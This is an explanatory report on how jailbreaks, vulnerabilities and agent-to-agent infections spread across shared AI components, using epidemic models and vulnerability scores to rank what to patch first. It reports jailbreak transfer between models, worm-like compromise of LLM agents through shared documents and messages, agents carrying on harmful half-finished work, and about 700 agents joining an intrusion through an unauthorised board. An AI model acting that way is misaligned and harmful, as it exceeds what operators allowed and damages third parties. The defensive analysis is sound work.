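A jailbreak counts as reliable here if it works on a model at least nine times in ten, and it carries over if it is just as reliable on the other model. Most of the drop in carry-over comes from changing the training run, and changing the data as well adds little. The most effective type of attack was the same in 67 per cent of pairs of models from one run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs on the same data. A developer who retrains a model from scratch on the same data should therefore test it again.

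Chang and colleagues also tested a close version of Jo's objection. On 1,212 of the prompts, they estimated how strong each type of attack was in general and how hard each request was to refuse, then removed both effects. The gap in correlation between same-run and separate-run pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so difficulty had been masking the influence of the common base rather than creating it.

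In the bottom row of the table, well over half of reliable jailbreaks carried over between models that shared no training run or data, so an exploit can work on many products that aren't built on the model it was made for. All 150 models had the same design and safety training, though, which probably raises that figure. None had more than a billion parameters. The automated judge also counted too many successes, putting the average success rate at 52.8 per cent, against 27.8 per cent after a human audit. The order of the three rows is better supported than the exact percentages.

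Real products adapt their base models far more than this experiment did. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models partly inherit their base model's weaknesses. How well an exploit transfers varies with how developers adapted each model.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured how readily models drop an answer when a user pushes back without new evidence. Models that had the same base but different later training gave way on different questions. The questions where one 70-billion-parameter model was weakest could be predicted with 90 per cent precision from its own previous training stage, but with 50 per cent precision from a sibling with the same base. Giving in to a user isn't a security exploit, but the result suggests that testing one descendant of a base model may not show how the others will behave.

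### Separate code, similar mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method in which several teams write the same program independently and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams' errors were independent, the chance of a wrong majority would shrink exponentially as versions were added. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a well-known 1986 experiment that the errors weren't independent, and a later partial replication with a different task found the same.

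AI coding tools have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the 1986 experiment in which 48 programs from five coding agents again shared many failures. It also cites a study of 224 programming problems and 12 models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

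AI infrastructure teams keep building the same functions, such as loading models, serving requests and connecting agents to tools. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 18 projects for *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* and compared the 232 that had enough detail. They found that the same kinds of flaw recurred across projects. Eleven vulnerabilities across seven projects let an attacker make a server fetch an address the attacker chose. Nine across five projects involved unsafe loading of model files, and 16 across four let someone exhaust a serving system's resources.

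Dong and colleagues then built an AI tool that looks for variants of a known vulnerability, meaning the same flaw in different code. Given eight known cases and 20 projects to search, it reported 31 candidates, and manual review confirmed 24. One flaw in LlamaFactory, a popular training framework, led to 12 findings in three other projects. Together with a separate case study, the search found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and maintainers have acknowledged 11 so far.

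The researchers picked projects with close counterparts, so these numbers don't give a rate for AI software in general. The tool also missed 45 flaws that the comparison tools found, so a project may still have flaws when the tool finds none.

The other three projects have variants of LlamaFactory's flaw rather than inherited copies, so LlamaFactory's patch doesn't fix them, and an exploit may need rewriting before it works there. Each project therefore needs its own entry in the ranking, with its own reach. Anyone, including attackers, can learn from a published fix what to look for, so maintainers of similar projects have good reason to check their own code as soon as it appears.

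### A separate rate for every pair

Transfer rates alone can sometimes decide a ranking. In the earlier worked example, the base model's flaw had a 0.5 chance of surviving into the fine-tuned model, and the base model ranked second. If the other numbers stay the same, a chance of 0 lowers the base model's reach to 6 and puts it last, while a chance of 1 raises its reach to 30 and puts it first.

Maintainers can't rely on a single published rate to estimate how many products an exploit works on. That rate applies to one component in one product, with that product's adaptation, filters and settings, and it can change whenever any of them does. A maintainer who can't test every product can test a sample, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If an exploit works on six of ten products picked at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

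It makes sense to start with the products whose results could change the repair order. In the worked example, that is the clinic's note-writer, which accounts for 20 of the 24 units between the base model's lowest and highest reach.

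## What changes when a compromised product can infect others?

The reach formula counts only the products that contain the flawed component. If a compromised product can infect others, those products may be only the first ones compromised, as when an attacker moves from the shop's assistant to the courier's agent and on to other shops.

When a compromised product can infect others, ranking components means working out whether the chain of infections will die out or keep growing. Epidemiologists solved much of this problem for diseases, and *Analysis and Control of Epidemics* (Nowzari, Preciado and Pappas, 2015) reviews how their answers apply to networks, including computer networks.

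### Two models of an outbreak

Epidemic models sort a population into groups and set the rates at which members move between them. In the SIS model, every product is either susceptible (S) or infected (I), and an infected product that recovers becomes susceptible again, as when a company wipes a compromised agent and restarts it with the flaw still in place. The SIR model adds a third group, removed (R), whose members can neither catch the infection nor pass it on. An agent enters this group when the company both cleans and patches it.

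In the simplest version, every product is equally likely to meet every other. Let p be the infected share of products, β the rate at which one infected product compromises others while nearly all are still susceptible, and δ the rate at which infected products recover. In the SIS model,

change in p = βp(1 − p) − δp

The first term is new infections, which slow down as fewer susceptible products remain, and the second is recoveries. Early on, p is tiny, so 1 − p is almost 1, and the infection grows if β is greater than δ and shrinks if β is smaller.

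If an infected product infects others at rate β and recovers at rate δ, it stays infected for 1/δ on average and infects β/δ others in that time. This ratio is the reproduction number. If it is above one, the infected share settles at 1 − δ/β. With β = 2 and δ = 1 per week, for example, half of the products are infected at any time, as products keep recovering and getting reinfected. Patching products during the clean-up prevents reinfection. This matches the SIR model, in which an outbreak starts under the same condition but ends by itself.

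The assumption that everyone meets everyone can be badly wrong. Nowzari and colleagues recount that scientists who used crude models based on it for SARS in China in 2002 and 2003 grossly overestimated the disease's reproduction number.

### The threshold on a network

A more realistic model gives each point i in a network its own chance of infection, pᵢ, and lets it catch the infection only from its neighbours:

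change in pᵢ = β × (sum of pⱼ over the neighbours j of i) × (1 − pᵢ) − δpᵢ

Here β is the rate along a single link. The arrangement of the links now matters, and the spectral radius, λ, summarises its effect. Suppose one point starts with one unit, and in each round every point passes a copy of what it holds to each of its neighbours. In a connected network, the total eventually grows by an average factor of λ per round. Formally, λ is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix that has a 1 for each link and a 0 everywhere else.

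Early in an outbreak, 1 − pᵢ is close to 1. The infection soon settles into its fastest-growing pattern, in which the chances around each point add up to λ times the chance at that point. The equation then becomes

change in pᵢ = (βλ − δ)pᵢ

so contagion dies out when βλ is less than δ. The factor 1 − pᵢ can only slow the spread, so dropping it doesn't hide any danger.

Nowzari and colleagues give a matching result for outbreaks that depend on chance. Below the threshold, a network of N points clears of infection in an average time of at most (log N + 1)/(δ − βλ), so even a very large network clears quickly. The expected duration starts to grow exponentially with N at some infection strength at or above the threshold, but as of 2015 nobody had proved that this strength is always the threshold itself.

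Suppose a central agent exchanges messages with 100 others that don't message one another. One unit at the hub becomes one unit at each of the 100 outer agents. In the next round, each outer agent sends one unit back, so the hub holds 100. The total has grown 100-fold in two rounds, or 10-fold per round on average, so λ is 10. Patching 36 outer agents leaves 64 and lowers λ to 8. Patching the hub instead removes every link and lowers λ to 0.

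Suppose β is 0.1 per day along each link and δ is 0.9 per day, both invented values. Before any patching, βλ is 1.0, which is greater than δ, so the outbreak is above the threshold. Patching either 20 outer agents or just the hub would bring it below. The average agent in this network has just under two links, so using the average in place of λ would give about 0.2 and lead to the wrong conclusion that the network is safe.

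The threshold also describes only the average outcome. Nowzari and colleagues note that on star-shaped networks like this one, an outbreak always has some chance of lasting far longer.

### Why a dependency graph looks safe

If the hub is instead a serving library and the 100 outer points are products that use it, the drawing looks the same, but the arrows run only outwards. One unit at the library becomes one unit at each product. No arrows leave the products, so nothing is passed on in the next round, and the spectral radius is 0.

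The same holds for any dependency graph without loops. The kth powers of a graph's eigenvalues add up to the number of k-step routes that end where they began, counting each starting point separately. Saha, Adiga and colleagues (2015) build their method on this standard identity in *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius To Control Epidemic Spread*. They apply it to networks with two-way links, but it also holds for one-way links. A graph without loops has no such routes of any length, so all its eigenvalues are 0.

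Every loop-free dependency graph is therefore safe by the threshold, however easily the exploit works. This is correct in the narrow sense that the compromise stops when it gets to the products at the end of the chain, but by then an exploit against the library may have compromised all 100 products. The spectral radius measures whether contagion can sustain itself, not how many products it hits on the way, so reach is the right measure for ranking components by inheritance.

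Some dependency graphs have loops. For example, a loop forms when a language model's articles end up in the training data for its next version. That loop takes as long as a round of training, so it is unlikely to cause a fast outbreak. Epidemic models are useful where a compromise can return quickly to the product it came from, such as among agents that exchange messages.

Many components need both measures, because their flaws give an attacker a first set of victims that then infect others. This spread matters even below the threshold, where R, the average number of others each victim compromises, is less than one. The total number of victims is then roughly the number of first victims divided by 1 − R. In an invented example, a plugin flaw opens 100 products, each of which infects 0.9 others on average, leading to about 1,000 victims in all. A library flaw that opens 600 isolated products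 compromises only those 600. If the harm per product is the same, the plugin should be patched first, even though the library has the larger reach.

### Stolen credentials create loops

Software packages can also infect one another, although their dependency graph has few loops. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm spread this way through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched for credentials. If it found any that allowed publishing, it used them to release infected versions of the developer's other packages. The worm then attacked people who installed those versions in the same way, and it spread to hundreds of packages.

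An infection could spread from packages to the developers who used them, as usual. Stolen credentials also let it spread from developers back to packages that other people depend on. This created loops, so the infection could continue after its first round.

Suppose that, in the example of the library and its 100 products, 25 of the products' developers hold credentials that can publish a new version of the library. One unit at the library becomes 100 units at the products, and 25 of these return to the library in the next round. The amount at the library therefore grows 25-fold over two rounds, so λ rises from 0 to 5, the square root of 25. Real loops may run through several packages and developers, but the arithmetic is similar.

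This changes which action is urgent. If the maintainer replaces the infected version but leaves the stolen credentials valid, the library can soon be infected again. Revoking the 25 credentials is only a mitigation, since it repairs none of the 100 products, but it blocks every route to reinfection and brings λ back to 0. A registry that can revoke credentials in bulk may therefore do more to stop such an outbreak than any single maintainer.

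### Choosing which points to patch

In these models, patching a product means deleting its point and all its links from the network. Targeted immunisation means choosing which points to delete deliberately instead of at random.

The simplest rule is to patch the points with the most links. It works on the star and often on networks with a few large hubs. In *Multiple Node Immunisation for Preventing Epidemics on Networks*, Emmerich, Nibbeling and colleagues (2020) tested a network of 100 points. Removing one hub with 37 links lowered λ by 1.455, while removing six smaller points with a combined 36 links lowered it by only 0.975.

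A more direct rule is to delete each candidate in turn and recalculate λ to see how far it falls, which is called the eigenvalue drop. This is easy to calculate for single points but not for sets, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 points out of 1,000. *Spectral Methods for Immunization of Large Networks* (Ahmad, Shabbir and colleagues, 2017) proves that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to find it in a reasonable time on every large network.

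NetShield, an earlier method that both papers discuss, estimates the drop for a set S with a score:

score(S) = sum of 2λuᵢ² over the points in S − sum of 2uᵢuⱼ over the linked pairs in S

Here uᵢ is point i's weight in the fastest-growing pattern of infection, scaled so that the squared weights add up to 1. The first sum is larger when the chosen points carry more of the infection. The second corrects for counting the link between two chosen neighbours twice.

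On the star, the hub's score is 10, which equals the real drop in λ. The score for 36 outer agents is 3.6, but the real drop is 2. Emmerich and colleagues explain that the score becomes less accurate as the set grows. A variant called NetShield+ therefore picks a few points at a time and recalculates λ and the weights after each batch.

### Two groups and a bridge

Emmerich and colleagues use a network of two dense groups joined by a bridge to show that counting links can mislead. Take an invented version with ten agents in each group, all of which exchange messages with everyone in their own group. A single agent between the groups communicates with one member of each. The spectral radius is 9.02, and the effect of one patch depends on who gets it:

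| Agent patched | Links | NetShield score | Actual drop in λ (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 2 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| A member in contact with the bridge | 10 | 0.94 | 0.011 |
| Any other member | 9 | 0.90 | 0.011 |

The bridge has the fewest links and the lowest score, but patching it lowers λ the most. So Emmerich and colleagues are right that choosing by number of links can pick the wrong agent. They also write that removing the bridge significantly reduces the eigenvalue, but the reduction is small in this example because any single patch leaves at least one group of ten complete, and that group alone keeps λ at 9 or above.

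The better reason to patch the bridge is that doing so stops an outbreak in one group from spreading to the other. This halves the number of agents at risk but hardly changes the spectral radius λ, so a ranking based only on λ would not reflect this benefit.

Patching one contact in each group lowers λ from 9.02 to 8, far more than any single patch can. The NetShield score picks this pair, although it is very inaccurate for single patches. A method that chooses the largest actual drop at each step does much worse. It patches the bridge first, and then no second patch lowers λ further, because one group of ten always remains complete. Its total drop is 0.023, about 2 per cent of the best pair's.

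This result contradicts Ahmad and colleagues' claim that choosing the patch that lowers λ most at each step always achieves at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible drop. The theorem they cite requires diminishing returns, meaning that a patch never achieves more after other patches than before them. In the two groups, patching the first contact lowers λ by 0.011, and then patching the second lowers it by about 1. The guarantee does hold for the NetShield score, but only as a share of the best possible score, and the score can be far from the real drop in λ.

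Saha and colleagues offer a guarantee for the spectral radius itself. They look for the lowest-cost set of links or points whose removal brings λ below a target T, where each removal can have a different cost. Their main method, GreedyWalk, repeatedly removes the link that breaks the most closed routes per unit of cost, until λ is within a small chosen margin of the target. The total cost is at most the lowest possible cost times a factor that grows with the logarithms of the number of points and of the largest number of links at any point. A slower method reduces that factor so that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

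Common shortcuts have no such guarantee. On some networks, ranking by links or by eigenvector weights can do worse than the best solution by a factor that grows with n/T², where n is the number of points. GreedyWalk also beat the shortcuts on every network Saha and colleagues tested, so its advantage isn't limited to contrived cases.

These methods assume that infection can cross every link in both directions. That is reasonable for agents that exchange messages, but not for packages and stolen credentials. When the shortlist is small, a coordinator can avoid the shortcuts by using a computer to calculate λ with each pair of candidates removed. A shortlist of 50 has only 1,225 pairs.

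### How many agents would need the patch?

A coordinator who doesn't know how agents are linked can't target a patch, and so needs to estimate how many agents must receive it if it goes out at random. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers for a rough estimate. It projects the spread of an attack through 40,000 agents running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source platform for personal AI agents. Each infected agent meets k = 5 others per cycle and infects each with probability a, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across the five language models tested. People clean a share γ of the infected agents in each cycle. Cleaned agents can be infected again, so this is a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model.

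The reproduction number in their projection is

R = ln(1 + ka) / −ln(1 − γ)

where the logarithms turn changes per cycle into continuous rates. If people clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, R is between 21 and 32. If they clean 50 per cent, 37 to 58 per cent of all agents are still infected in the long run.

Zhang and colleagues don't calculate how many agents would need a patch, but it follows from their formula. If a share v of agents, chosen at random, has a perfect patch, an infected agent can infect only 1 − v as many others, so ka becomes ka(1 − v). Spread stops when R falls to one, which happens when

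v = 1 − γ / ((1 − γ)ka)

| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | R | Infected in the long run without patches | Share to patch at random (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21–32 | 95–97% | 97–99% |
| 50% | 1.6–2.4 | 37–58% | 50–76% |

A common shortcut, 1 − 1/R, would give 95–97 per cent and 37–58 per cent in the last column. These figures are too low here because R depends on the logarithm of the number of new infections and so falls more slowly than that number.

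The second row depends heavily on when people clean infected agents. The formula in effect lets them clean an agent in the same cycle it is infected. If new infections have to wait until the next cycle, the share to patch in the second row rises to 75–88 per cent, while the first row barely changes.

The calculation also assumes that patches are perfect. If a patch blocks only 80 per cent of attempts, the range of 50–76 per cent becomes 63–95 per cent. With 5 per cent cleaning, a patch that blocks 95 per cent of attempts can't stop the spread even if every agent has it. More generally, patching one flaw may close only one of several ways in when an attacker adapts to each target, according to Guan, Blanchard and colleagues in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*.

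The formula's weakest assumption is that agents mix evenly. In the star network, patching 36 per cent of the outer agents lowers λ by only 20 per cent, so random patching can be less effective than the formula predicts. Targeted patching can be far more effective, because patching the hub alone ends the outbreak. The number of contacts also matters. In another of Zhang and colleagues' projections, agents with an average success rate and one contact per cycle instead of five don't sustain the outbreak when people clean half of the infected agents each time.

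Cleaning and patching can partly replace each other. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, R falls below one without any patches once people clean more than 67 to 81 per cent of infected agents per cycle, depending on the model. This contradicts their conclusion that frequent cleaning can't prevent a large outbreak by itself, though few organisations could clean that fast.

### What experiments have measured

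In experiments, infection has spread among agents less evenly than the projection assumes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations in which each assistant works for a different user and has no direct contact with the others, so compromise can pass only through documents that the users share. The larger simulations consisted of 12 runs of 30 assistants each, with three runs for each of four language models. The infection eventually reached between 60 and 100 per cent of the assistants, depending on the model.

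The number of infected assistants rose at a roughly constant rate, by about one every two time steps, instead of doubling at regular intervals. In a set of smaller simulations, a clean assistant that read a contaminated document caught the infection 69 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55 per cent of the documents that clean assistants read were contaminated. This suggests that how often assistants encountered the infection limited its spread more than how well they resisted it.

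In the larger runs, each assistant infected by step 15 went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. These figures are far below 21 to 32, but they don't refute the projection. Each run had only 30 assistants, and six to ten of them were already infected by step 15. Even if those had caused every later infection, the average could not have exceeded about three to five. The estimates are also rough, since they come from three runs per model, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the highest estimate.

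The most active 20 per cent of infected assistants caused 69 per cent of transmissions, while 53 per cent infected no others. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, so starting with the best-connected assistants would have caught them. With one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others, and this approach would have helped less.

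One document in a DeepSeek run kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Cleaning the assistants would not have been enough, because they could have caught the infection again from the same file. The network should therefore include shared documents as separate points, and a widely read one may need attention before any assistant does.

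*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a single step in the chain by giving agents unfinished work that another agent had already turned towards a harmful goal. The agents carried out harmful actions in 40 to 95 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. An agent that looks safe when tested alone may therefore be easy to infect. The experiment did not test whether agents would pass the behaviour on, and the researchers say they have not shown a self-sustaining outbreak.

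They also found unplanned links. For example, two supposedly separate runs of mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent that researchers use to evaluate language models, could exchange data over a shared default network. Turning off the second run's network access closed the route. As with reach, overlooking a link can only make λ look lower than it is.

The same paper also describes how METR and Redwood, two AI safety research organisations, investigated the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. This shows that large groups of agents can form contacts their operators never intended, but not that the agents infected one another. They may have found the board independently or worked from the same inputs.

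### A cure that spreads

A patch protects only the agent that has it, which is why random patching needs such high coverage. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence that spreads by itself. The defender controls a few agents that watch for signs of the attack. When one detects the attack, it creates a harmless item that other agents choose over the malicious one. Those agents recover and pass the harmless item on.

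In simulations with 128 agents, the defender controlled four, or about 3 per cent. By round 50, 0 to 3 per cent of agents were still infected, compared with 94 to 99 per cent without the defence. The researchers prove that the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the attack converts cured ones. A second attack, designed with knowledge of the cure, infected far fewer agents at its peak than the first.

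These results come from one simulated environment where every agent used the same language model, so the cure might spread less well among products that use different models. The cure also depends on agents accepting material from one another, which is how the attack spreads too.

The cure also arrived late, and by round 32 between 84 and 92 per cent of agents had been infected at least once. Infections peaked lower, at about 40 per cent of agents at once, when the defender controlled 16 agents instead of four. A late cure still prevents much of the harm if the main harm is lost working time. But if each agent leaks its customers' records as soon as an attacker controls it, most of the damage happens before the cure arrives, so a patch installed beforehand is worth much more.

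## Do the usual vulnerability scores show which shared component matters most?

Most security teams start from public scores rather than a dependency graph. These scores exist for most flaws with a CVE number and take seconds to look up. Four of the tools below are well established, and the fifth, LEV, is a proposal. Applying all five to one real flaw shows how little they reflect reach.

The flaw is CVE-2025-6514, in mcp-remote, a small package that connects an AI application on a user's computer to a remote MCP server. A hostile server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as vulnerable. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

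| Tool | What it measures | Result for mcp-remote |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity, from 0 to 10 | 9.6 (critical) |
| EPSS | Chance that attackers exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | 77% on 5 November 2026 |
| KEV catalogue | Whether exploitation is confirmed | Not listed as of May 2026 |
| LEV | Chance that attackers have already exploited the flaw | 40% or 92% over four months, depending on the EPSS version (own arithmetic) |
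| SSVC | Which action to take | Exploitation: none; automatable: no; technical impact: total |

### A severity score for one copy of the flaw

Most vendors and vulnerability databases publish scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. The current version is 4.0, but many records, including MITRE's record for mcp-remote, have only a version 3.1 score.

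Version 3.1 has eight basic inputs. Four describe how easy the attack is, three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and scope records whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component. The mcp-remote attack works over a network, is simple and needs no account, though the user has to do something first. All three kinds of damage are rated high, and the scope is rated "changed".

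Scope is the closest CVSS 3.1 comes to measuring reach. Without the change in scope, mcp-remote would have scored 8.8 instead of 9.6 (own arithmetic, using the version 3.1 formula). The extra 0.8 is the same whether the package is in one product or 10,000. Version 4.0 replaces scope with three ratings for damage to other systems. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-6514 mcp-remote* (2025) rates all three as high, but they don't count products either. FIRST acknowledges in its guidance for version 4.0 that there is no prescribed way to score a flaw along a long supply chain, as *Propagation-Based Vulnerability Impact Assessment for Software Supply Chains* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out.

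The inputs are also partly a matter of opinion. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB* (2025) compares the ratings of VulDB, a vulnerability database, with those of analysts at NIST, the US standards institute. The two agreed on 210 of 320 inputs, or 65.6 per cent. The sample is small and covers a single scorer, but it suggests that a difference of a few tenths between two components' scores means little. The mcp-remote flaw has only one rating, set by JFrog, the security company that also issued its CVE number. In November 2026 NIST's database still listed the flaw as "Deferred", according to a copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

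### Fourteen critical flaws out of 24

Severity scores are even less helpful for choosing among AI plugins, because so many get the top ratings. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE database for flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. Most of the 119 results had nothing to do with AI, since "MCP" is also an abbreviation in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, left 24 flaws.

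Of the 24 flaws, 14 are rated critical, seven high, two medium and one low. A team with time to fix only five would have to choose among 14 with the same rating. He et al. suggest that the ratings are high because MCP servers often have privileged access to files, databases and other services. If so, each score is reasonable, but the scores are a poor way to rank the flaws.

Eleven of the flaws are in servers, eight in client software and five in software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build MCP products. He and colleagues judge that SDK flaws have the widest reach, because every project that depends on an SDK inherits its flaws. One of these, in the official TypeScript SDK, let a malicious web page reach services on the user's machine. It is rated high, one level below critical, so a team fixing flaws in order of severity would fix all 14 critical ones first,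 including three in a single server for the version-control tool Git. He and colleagues didn't count how many projects use each component, so we can't tell from their data how far wrong that order is.

He and colleagues claim to have kept every known high-severity MCP case from public advisories, but their dataset of 24 flaws omits mcp-remote, which scores 9.6, even though they cite JFrog's article about it. They also label one of the Git flaws critical, while their reference list gives it a score between 8.0 and 8.9, which CVSS classes as high. The exact split between critical and high is therefore uncertain, but 21 of the 24 flaws would remain in those two bands even if a few moved from one to the other.

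### Will anyone use it?

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes the scores for free and updates them daily. GitHub (2024) shows them in its advisory database next to each flaw's percentile, the share of other flaws with a lower score.

EPSS has the best published evidence of the five tools, although that evidence comes from its makers. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) compared two ways of choosing which of about 239,000 flaws to fix, and checked which ones attackers exploited over the following 30 days.

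| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those fixes that attackers' targets needed | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | 47% | About the same |

EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. These scores depend on the exploitation that the makers' data sources can detect. If attacks on plugins that run on personal computers are harder to detect than attacks on public servers, the model will be less accurate for those plugins than these overall scores suggest.

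The score for mcp-remote has changed enormously:

| Date | EPSS score for mcp-remote |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | 0.04% |
| September 2025 | 0.28% |
| 22 May 2026 | 16.06% |
| 24 May 2026 | 12.17% |
| 15 June 2026 | 47.21% |
| 5 November 2026 | 77.03% |

The first figure comes from Arawa's *CVE-2025-6514*, the second from Fluid Attacks and the last from GCVE. The other three are in cvelogic's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), which attributes the jump on 15 June to growing interest among attackers. The release of EPSS version 5 that day explains the jump better, because other flaws' scores moved at the same time, some up and some down. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* records a rise from 0.04 to 0.71 per cent, and cvelogic's *CVE-2025-6213* a fall from 2.21 to 0.65 per cent. A fixed EPSS threshold therefore needs to be checked again after each new version.

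A team that acted only on scores above 10 per cent would not have patched mcp-remote in September 2025. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a low probability can be right even if attackers later target the flaw. But the maintainer of a widely used component may want to act before attackers become interested, since the fix still has to reach everyone downstream.

EPSS can't stand in for q in the reach formula. A score of 77 per cent for mcp-remote means that exploitation somewhere is likely, and a single victim would make the forecast correct. It doesn't mean that attackers will compromise 77 per cent of the products that contain the component. Popular components may score higher indirectly, because the model uses data from web discussion and internet scans, but none of its inputs is a count of the products that contain a component.

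### Has anyone used it already?

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. Each entry sets a deadline for federal agencies to act. thrunt's *Advantive VeraCore SQL Injection Vulnerability* reproduces an entry that CISA added on 10 March 2025, which gave agencies until 31 March to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, stop using the product. The entry lists one vendor and one product, and has no field for other products that contain the same code.

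A KEV listing is a strong reason to act, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a flaw is safe. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) shows mcp-remote as unlisted in May 2026. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, Mell and Spring (2025) warn that such lists may be incomplete and that some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate.

They propose a measure to help with both problems. Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, or LEV, estimates the chance that attackers have already exploited a flaw, using its past EPSS scores. In its simpler form, for a series of complete 30-day windows,

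LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the EPSS score for one window. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* describes a second form that divides each score by 30 to get a chance for every single day. It uses more of the score's history but takes more computing.

If mcp-remote's score had stayed at 47.21 per cent for four one-month windows, the chance of past exploitation would be 1 − 0.5279⁴, or about 92 per cent. With the score of 12.17 per cent from just before EPSS version 5, it would be only 40 per cent. The choice of EPSS version can therefore more than double the estimate, although nothing about the flaw has changed. The calculation also assumes that the windows are independent, which is doubtful because attackers who ignored a flaw last month may well ignore it this month too.

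Mell and Spring published no performance figures for LEV and asked industry to help produce them. LEV can suggest which flaws are missing from a KEV list. For ranking shared components, it gives no more information about reach than EPSS does. Its output lists affected products, but that list depends on what databases have recorded, and cvelogic's entry for mcp-remote lists none.

### A tree that asks about suppliers

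Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, gives a recommended action instead of a number. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first version in 2019, a year after criticising CVSS. Users answer a few questions in a decision tree. People who write patches, people who install them and people who coordinate disclosure have separate trees because they make different decisions.

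CISA publishes answers to three of the questions for many CVEs. It answered them for mcp-remote 24 minutes after the record appeared, giving exploitation as "none", automatable as "no" and technical impact as "total". GCVE's copy of the record showed the same answers 16 months later. "None" means that no exploit has been publicly demonstrated, but *CVE-2025-6514*, by the security vendor Strobes, lists exploits as available. If Strobes is right, CISA's answer is out of date. An organisation also has to judge how much it depends on the product before it can reach a decision, so CISA's three answers don't give a ranking.

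One question in the coordinator's tree is whether one supplier or several are responsible for the vulnerable component and its fix. The answer tells a coordinator how many suppliers to call, and so how much coordination the fix needs, but it doesn't measure the component's reach. A shared component that one maintainer can repair for everyone will always get the lower answer. For mcp-remote the answer is "one" no matter how many products use it, because the package has a single source. A flaw that ten small projects had each written separately would count as "multiple", even if hardly anyone used them.

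The only information about a downstream product in GCVE's record comes from Red Hat, which lists one product as known not to be affected. Red Hat's statement uses VEX, the format that Nguyen and colleagues want to extend to AI models. If every downstream company published such statements, a coordinator could add them up.

### Tracing calls through 100 Java flaws

Ruan and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to include reach in a vulnerability score. Their method starts with the functions that a patch changed, since these probably contain the flaw, and uses a language model to discard changes unrelated to security. It then follows the dependency graph to downstream projects, keeping only those whose code calls a vulnerable function, directly or through other packages.

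They tested it on 100 known flaws in Maven, the main collection of Java packages, which had about 660,000 projects and 15 million releases. For a 2016 flaw in the data-processing system Hadoop, 1,543 projects declared a dependency on the flawed package. Of these, 491 depended on a vulnerable version, 373 of those imported any of its code, and 228 called the vulnerable functions. Counting every project that depended on a vulnerable version would have more than doubled the estimate of the flaw's direct reach. The average error across all 100 flaws was much larger, as the checks on imports and calls removed 94.9 per cent of releases.

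Ruan and colleagues turn the results into a Vulnerability Propagation Scoring System, or VPSS:

breadth = ln(1 + 500 × (5a + 2.5b + 3c + 1.5d))

depth = 1 + (longest chain + average chain) / 20

VPSS = 10 × (1 − e^(−2 × breadth × depth))

Here a is the share of all projects that the flaw affects directly, and b is the share it affects through other projects. The variables c and d are the same shares for individual releases. A chain is the number of steps from the flawed package to an affected one. Direct users get more weight because attackers are more likely to be able to exploit the flaw in them.

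The Hadoop flaw had the highest score, 7.35 at disclosure, and still scored 6.86 after 24 months. Most of the others scored much lower, and scores generally fell over time. One flaw's score rose from 6.95 to 7.19 in its first month, possibly because downstream projects were slow to update.

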